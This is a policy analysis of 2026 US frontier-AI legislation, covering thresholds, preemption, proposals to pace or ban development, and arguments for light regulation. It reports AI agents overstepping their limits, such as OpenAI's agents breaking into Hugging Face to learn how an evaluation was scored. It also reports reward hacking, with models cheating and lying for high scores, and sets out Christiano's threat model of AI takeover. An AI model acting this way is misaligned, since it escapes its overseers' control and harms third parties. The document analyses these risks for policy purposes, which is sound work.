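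### How the thresholds age

A count of training operations is easy to check, and a developer knows it before training ends. But it measures only the computation used to train a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less.

Suppose a company trains a model in January 2027 with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold. If training keeps getting 2.5 times more efficient each year, the rate that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reported in 2023, the computation needed for an equally capable model after *t* years is:

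operations needed = (2 × 10^26) ÷ 2.5^t

The compute needed to match the first model falls below SB 53's threshold after about nine months and reaches 8 × 10^25 after one year. By the autumn of 2027, a second company could therefore train an equally capable model without any obligations under SB 53. Training such a model would still exceed the EU's lower threshold for a little over three years. The efficiency figure is an average from several years ago, and the true rate could be faster or slower, but any steady gain eventually brings the compute below both thresholds.

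How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. A compute threshold will keep covering the newest and largest models, because their developers use more computation every year. That is enough if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced models. But a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon in 2027 could still do so in 2029, even if it was ordinary by then. Defences may or may not have improved in the meantime.

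The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and take gains in algorithmic efficiency into account, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower them. The restriction protects small companies from an agency that keeps extending its reach, and 10^26 operations will become affordable to many more firms. But it also means only Congress could close the gap in the example. The EU AI Act lets the Commission move its threshold in either direction. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes each year, but legislators decide whether to adopt them.

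Lieu's bill instead sets its threshold in money, covering systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. This threshold weakens faster, because chips get cheaper while algorithms improve. Combined with better algorithms, the 1.4-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reported cuts the cost of reaching a given ability by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that costs $200 million today would fall below the threshold in under seven months. Read literally, the clause could even exempt an existing model that nobody had retrained, because $130 million of computation would cost about $93 million a year later. To address this, the bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year, but doesn't specify whether to loosen or tighten them.

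Revenue tests spare universities and small firms, and efficiency gains don't affect the tests, but they miss a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the FRONTIER Act's spending test for catching developers with modest revenue and enormous budgets. The test does catch them, but a laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because the higher tiers also require revenue. It would not need a framework or an audit, or a release report if it never released a model, though it could still be subject to an emergency order.

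A capability trigger directly addresses what worries lawmakers. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even below 10^25 operations if its abilities or reach justify that, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines its target by what a system can do. Such triggers are only as reliable as the tests behind them. A sensible law would use a compute or spending threshold to decide which developers must run tests, and the results to decide their other obligations. The FRONTIER Act works roughly this way, although the developer chooses the danger levels in the framework.

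Its rules for verifiers adapt best to a fast-moving field. A verifier must file a new report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds because of new capabilities, and it loses its licence if its methods become obsolete. The thresholds, by contrast, are reviewed only every two years. In that time, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 11-fold even if it doubled only every seven months. ARI proposes a trigger based on the pace of progress itself. Developers would report every quarter, and after any material change, on how far AI has automated their own research.

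### One federal law or fifty state ones

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has divided supporters of the federal bill more than any safety rule in it. Obernolte and Trahan first released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on how people use AI. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written, partly because it would override too many state laws.

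The July bill is narrower in subject. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Those areas cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and Trahan's summary names all three laws as targets. The length of the ban is less clear. The summary gives no expiry date, but in September Roll Call still described the bill as overriding state laws for three years.

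Companies want to follow a single standard rather than fifty. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small firms, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His example came from online safety, where some laws require age checks and also restrict the data needed to make them. The argument is currently weaker for frontier AI, because the three existing state laws cover only a few very large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine also consider these laws so similar that they already amount to a national standard in practice, while Skadden see an emerging patchwork. The audits in Illinois support Skadden's view, and every new state law could add another difference.

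Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected at the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He had sponsored a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers later signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

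The administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, the president directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some of them as already preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws.

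Trahan has changed her position since the election. Her new outline, dated 19 November, proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law stays in force if it protects people better than the federal one. It is easy to tell which law does so when one gives developers 72 hours to report and the other gives them 15 days, but harder when the laws require different audits. Illinois will require a yearly check that every large developer followed its plan, while the federal bill adds, for the biggest developers only, a twice-yearly check of whether the plan is good enough. If Congress adopts floor preemption, it should name who compares the laws, or the courts will spend years on it.

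### The Congress that meets in January

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but voters who are angry about data centres don't necessarily support audits of frontier models.

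The first dispute is over who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House, but he lost the leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Losing Obernolte would leave the bill without its lead Republican sponsor when it will need Republican votes.

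Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On the current count, that means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even getting a bill past a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, four more than Democrats have.

Trump has called the alarm about AI a "hoax", and his White House fought a modest bill in a Republican state. Given that record, he would probably veto a stand-alone bill that made verifiers mandatory and left strong state laws in place. A narrower bill has better chances. His September accord with the companies already allows for outside auditors, and the Associated Press notes that it left room for later regulation. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the AP that Democrats could align their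 proposals with the White House's own list from March, which includes protecting children and holding down electricity costs. That list contains nothing like an emergency order. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, as members of both parties are now trying to attach chip export controls to the annual defence bill.

States may well act before the federal government. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and any of those states could copy the Illinois law.

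## The case for slowing or stopping development

No American law in force limits how fast a company may improve its models. A developer that publishes its safety framework and reports its incidents can start training the next model whenever it likes. Some researchers and politicians, and recently several heads of AI companies, think the speed itself is the problem. If models improve faster than people learn to test and control them, auditors will be reporting on models that developers have already replaced.

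Proposals to slow or stop development vary in strength. Pacing lets capabilities keep growing, but more slowly. A temporary pause stops the training of the most advanced systems until developers or the government meet a condition. A ban on superintelligence permanently prohibits one kind of system. Amodei wants pacing and rejects a general stop, while Senator Sanders wants both a pause and a ban.

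### A letter asking for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The letter did not call for anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

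A chief executive could slow their own company without government permission, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described why none wants to go first. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing, because it can win the market if its rival slows and avoids falling behind if its rival races, so both race. A promise to slow down changes this only if each laboratory can see whether the other is keeping it and breaking it is penalized.

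Company heads have made conditional offers to slow or pause AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing alongside other leading laboratories.

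### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

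His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
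3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the failures that researchers need to understand, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

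On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

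The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers that offer hardly worth commenting on. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that a model nobody can stop is six generations away. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, less than three months. On the same assumption, the waits that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. The delay would probably be shorter in either case, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during the wait.

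### Christiano's case for slowing now

In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, made the most detailed argument for stronger measures to slow AI development. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made ChatGPT possible, and headed safety at the U.S. government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026.

He first argues that companies train models by rewarding high scores, which produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. No available remedy works reliably yet.

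Christiano expects AI progress to become much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. This could produce billions of agents that outdo the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. He expects them to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons.

He defines a takeover as a situation in which such systems pursue their own goals and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the U.S. military. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. The main differences he sees are that the agents did not regard humans as obstacles and did not aim to take full control.

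Christiano sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, including some risk in the next 6 to 12 months. He gives no firm number because there is no model to calculate one from and no class of similar events to compare. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he says, the odds would be roughly even. He hopes they will take more care and that the probability is much lower, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

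He thinks developers should probably slow down now, while they build the security, governance and risk management that would let them slow down more sharply later. He thinks they may have to stop development along its current path altogether. For now, he asks for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and these requests overlap heavily with Amodei's. He is much less confident than Amodei, who writes that the right choices can make the risks very small.

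The weakest step in this argument is the one from cheating to seeking power, because the two elements that Christiano found missing from the attack are the ones that define a takeover. Still, the case for slowing development holds even if the risk is far below 50%, since a tenth of that would be a 5% chance of losing control of the world.

Delay also has a downside. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. That is a strong argument against a long pause for anyone who thinks a takeover very unlikely, but it is weak for anyone whose estimate of the risk is near Christiano's.

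### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House version covers AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

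Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until that department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. The pause has no fixed end date, so a president could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts in the department empty. On a strict reading, it would also stop a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous behaviour, unless the bill makes an exception.

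The sponsors have given two definitions of the AI they would permanently ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some models already on sale fit that description. The Standard describes the House bill as covering systems that surpass human abilities across most fields. That definition is narrower, but it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with typical people or the best ones. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, which a developer could hardly test for safely.

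People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the summary, companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill has not left committee and will expire when this Congress ends in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce it, wants her party to make a pause and a ban its top priority on the first day of the next Congress. The administration has already ruled out even compulsory licences for new models.

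### What companies paused in 2026

Companies have held back some work without any law requiring it. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) and Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cover the later pauses.

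| Company | What it held back | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Stronger controls after the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Restarted on 28 August | As above |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Alignment and security work |
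| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No fixed end; OpenAI wanted more safeguards first | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | More time for security and alignment |

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), one incident behind OpenAI's September pause involved an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November, and that the company will extend the delay if safety work has not gone well enough by January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another, but continued its smaller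 research projects.

These pauses were short compared with what Christiano has in mind. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about a quarter in six weeks. A company can also keep improving an existing model while it delays pretraining the next one. The pauses do show that a leading laboratory can stop an expensive training run and survive, which makes it harder to claim that competition makes any delay impossible.

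### How anyone could tell

A limit on the pace needs something to measure. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November, when he published OpenAI's records of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Over a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave each actual token)

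A lower score is better. At 0.99, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and at 0.76, about 47%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists what OpenAI's models could do at each level. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold fluent conversations. GPT-4, at 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. A model at about 0.76 began answering long-open questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

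OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a score that none will pass until monitoring has reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cited Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

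Scores from different companies can't be compared directly. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 25%. If one treats the word as a single token, it scores 1.39, while if the other splits it into two tokens and gives each 50%, it scores 0.69 per token for the same prediction. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference if all the models read the same text. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

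Cheating is a harder problem for the proposal to limit pretraining perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that always gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its log-perplexity would be infinite, so it would pass any minimum. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one. Perplexity limits also don't account for improvements made after pretraining, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think those might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider scheme with a reasonable third party as judge.

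Computing power is easier to count. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days. An inspector could find that many chips, but would need the developer's records to know whether they were training a new model or serving customers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

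Both measures therefore need people inside the company. Embedded evaluators could read the training code and logs, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Employees know more than any visitor, and they can already raise an alarm. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. But employees could report a breach of a speed limit only after someone had defined the limit.

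### Rivals, jumps and motives

The most common objection is that China won't stop. If American laboratories led by eight months and halved their pace while Chinese ones continued at full speed, the lead would last 16 months, or eight if the Americans stopped completely. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and he and Mowshowitz think America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

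But those restrictions make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump also rejected the plan, saying "whoever wins AI wins". An incident hotline between the US and Chinese governments is a start, but neither has agreed to slow AI development.

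Häggström draws the opposite conclusion from the same impasse. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, because if he would not, China is not his real objection.

Another worry is that delayed progress will arrive all at once, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. During a cap on training, researchers would keep finding better methods, and a company that broke the cap or outlasted it could apply them all together. Suppose a halt lasts a year and developers then catch up in six months. They would make 18 months of progress in six, three times the normal rate, just when society needed time to adjust. Holding back finished models also creates an overhang. Musk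 suggested that developers were more likely to do this than to slow research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the earlier delay prevents. In the example, models would be weaker for the whole 18 months than they would have been without the cap, and safety researchers could use that time. A government could also lift the cap gradually or never. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research into better training methods too, although inspectors would find this harder to check than the number of chips.

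Finally, the people calling for restraint are ahead in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. It raised $81 billion on 19 November, ten days after announcing two new models and eleven days before announcing its delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay.

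Amodei thinks that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause is another reason for doubt. None of this makes the dangers he describes less real, and Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes them worse. But it does affect who should control any slowdown. Someone who distrusts Amodei has good reason to want the law to require the 60-to-90-day wait, with an agency deciding when it ends.

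## The case for regulating lightly

Opponents of binding rules don't want an agency to have power over a company's research. The Trump administration, the libertarian Cato Institute and several technology executives would rather rely on voluntary agreements and existing law, with few new rules for frontier developers. They think a bad rule could do great harm without anyone noticing, for example by preventing the discovery of a drug that patients would never know they had missed. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that both parties are losing sight of AI's enormous potential benefits.

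Many people who favour light regulation expect AI to advance quickly. Trump says it will eclipse the Industrial Revolution (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). In September he ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", a name the White House says captures the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, as noted earlier, thinks superintelligence is in sight. Someone who expects such rapid progress sees more to lose from a year's delay than a sceptic does.

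### What regulators can know

*Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), an opinion article in Colorado Politics, argues that Congress will never write technical requirements fast enough to keep up with frontier models. It recommends that Congress legislate broad principles, leave testing methods to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and regulate what people use AI for. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also favours regulating sector by sector.

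Colorado offers the best example of a law written too early. In *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, the newsletter writer lockestep1776 recounts how the state adopted the country's first comprehensive AI law in May 2024 and then postponed its start twice. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, before the law had taken effect, the legislature voted 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House to replace it, dropping the duty of care and the risk assessments.

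But National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* says Colorado's duties fall on organisations that deploy high-risk systems. The state was therefore regulating uses, as advocates of light regulation recommend, and still faced lawsuits. Those lawsuits make it hard to tell whether legislators thought the law unworkable or just wanted to avoid a fight in court.

In *«التحكيم».. لجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي أكثر أماناً*, published in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad, a member of Congress argues that tests of neural networks have limited reliability because nobody can fully explain how the networks reach their results. Even good transparency laws therefore offer little comfort, in the legislator's view. The article proposes a referee instead of a regulator that writes safety rules in advance. The referee, a Commerce Department centre, would find the safest products already on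 the market for each type of risk, such as cybersecurity, and make them the standard for the rest. Models that met the standard would be protected from liability under state law for that risk, and the standard would rise as developers competed.

A referee that judges AI models against the safest one on the market doesn't have to predict what models will be like in 2029. But it needs reliable tests as much as a regulator does, and if every model on the market were dangerous, it would still base its standard on the least dangerous one.

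Regulators' ignorance is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules. It is a weaker objection to compulsory incident reports, which, as Casper and colleagues argued, would give regulators information they lack. It also doesn't justify letting companies decide for themselves, because they can't predict everything their models will do either.

### Who pays for compliance

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose a safety framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $20 million a year. That would be 4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales,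 but 0.04% for one with $50 billion.

The $20 million figure is invented. There is no sound estimate of what the EU's rules on general-purpose models or the state frontier laws cost a developer. New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect yet, and California's is less than a year old. Claims that these laws are ruinous for small firms, or that they cost next to nothing, are guesses.

The state laws already address part of the objection, because most of their duties apply only to large developers. A start-up with $20 million in sales doesn't need a framework or an auditor, although a company approaching $500 million might hesitate to exceed that amount. Some conflicts between states are also easy to resolve. As lockestep1776 points out, a developer facing different deadlines for incident reports in California and New York will follow the shorter one.

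Small companies have a stronger complaint about informal rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, August 2026) reports objections to a federal framework that the government had discussed with the largest companies but not published. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point in a column excerpted in Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*. He cites policy analyst Adam Thierer, who says an informal national-security review can hold up a model with little public explanation. A wealthy laboratory can wait, but Pethokoukis thinks the process is impossible for a start-up that publishes open models. A published law with a revenue threshold could well be easier on that start-up than a secret voluntary process.

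### Laws already on the books

Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not the intruder uses AI. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the attorney general to prioritise such cases under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The law firm Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that the order creates no new offences. The FTC is also investigating leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

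Relying on existing law has advantages. Courts don't need to forecast what AI will do, since they decide after the fact who caused the harm and whether that party was at fault. Liability can reach developers of any size. A developer that expects to pay for damage its models cause has a reason to test them, even for dangers that no legislator has thought of.

The attack on Hugging Face shows a weakness in this approach. The main federal computer-crime law targets people who intentionally access a computer without permission. METR thinks OpenAI's agents broke in mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove that any person intended the break-in. Hugging Face could more plausibly sue for negligence, but a victim has to know whom to sue, and OpenAI itself took nine days to trace the attack to its agents. Compulsory incident reporting would make liability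 more effective.

In practice, damages are also limited by what a developer can pay. Amodei fears an attack that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A smaller developer could never pay that much. Even OpenAI, which is reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, might be unable to, because its value could collapse after such a disaster.

The administration hasn't yet decided how far existing law goes, so it can't be confident that existing law is enough. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whose tasks include studying whether current liability laws can hold AI companies responsible. Its report is due after 120 days, around the start of February.

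### The lead over China

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump rejects calls for a slowdown because he thinks America must stay ahead of China. America's lead appears to be short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier. That estimate covers only cybersecurity tasks, however, and American laboratories may have better models they haven't released.

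How much a rule would reduce the lead depends on what it delays. A draft of Executive Order 14409 asked developers to let the government examine certain models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their products, and the final order reduced the maximum to 30 days, according to the education-technology association EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

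If America leads China by four months and every American release must wait 30 days while work on the next model continues, the lead in released models falls to about three months and stays there. With a 90-day wait, it falls to about one month. A rule that delays development itself reduces the lead more, because the delay adds up from one model to the next. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model can help build its successor is such a rule. Incident reports delay almost nothing. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to a pause but a weak one to reporting requirements.

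The administration's chip policy also undermines its argument. If a few months' lead matters enough to rule out safety tests, it should also matter when selling chips to China. Yet Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now counts both firms as Chinese military companies. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months for permission to sell the company's H200 chips in China. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s there.

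Some binding rules could protect America's lead. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress make companies fix their security before they train anything more powerful. He thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models, though he offers no proof. A stolen copy would immediately erase the lead in that model, so a company that underinvests in security puts the country's lead at risk as well as its own business.

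### Models anyone can download

Congress can regulate OpenAI, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people around the world have copied it onto their own computers. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On that estimate, keeping a dangerous ability out of American products would delay its spread by about four months, and American customers would lose the use of it.

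Pethokoukis would welcome competition from open models just behind the frontier, at least if super-advanced AI isn't close. He cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 seem cheap only because OpenAI and Anthropic are short of computing power and charge more as a result. Pethokoukis still accepts that foreign models bring security problems, including user data flowing to Chinese servers and tampered model files. He wants targeted rules for AI in government systems, sensitive data, and the models that large American platforms distribute.

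A short gap can also support stricter rules. Suppose a test in January shows that a closed model can break into the software that small hospitals use. By about May, anyone may be able to download a model that does the same. If the developer has to report the result in January, hospitals have about four months to fix their software. If nobody tests the model, hospitals may not learn of the problem until they are attacked. Executive Order 14409 follows similar reasoning. It lets selected partners use powerful models early to strengthen critical infrastructure, and its list of organisations that need better security tools includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

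The gap therefore weakens the case for rules meant to keep an ability permanently out of reach, and strengthens the case for early warning. American law can also prevent an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, but it cannot undo publication or bind a laboratory in Beijing.

### A review without a licence

The administration came close to a stricter policy than Executive Order 14409. In May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, it considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. Its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical version of the order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the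 signing. Trump signed the final order on 2 June.

Under the order, officials develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this process authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release. Congress could still require licences, and a president could remove that wording with another order.

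The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps in the order. A major developer could refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. The order also provides no new funding.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directive described earlier led Anthropic to take two models offline. So developers could decline a review, but the government might still intervene.

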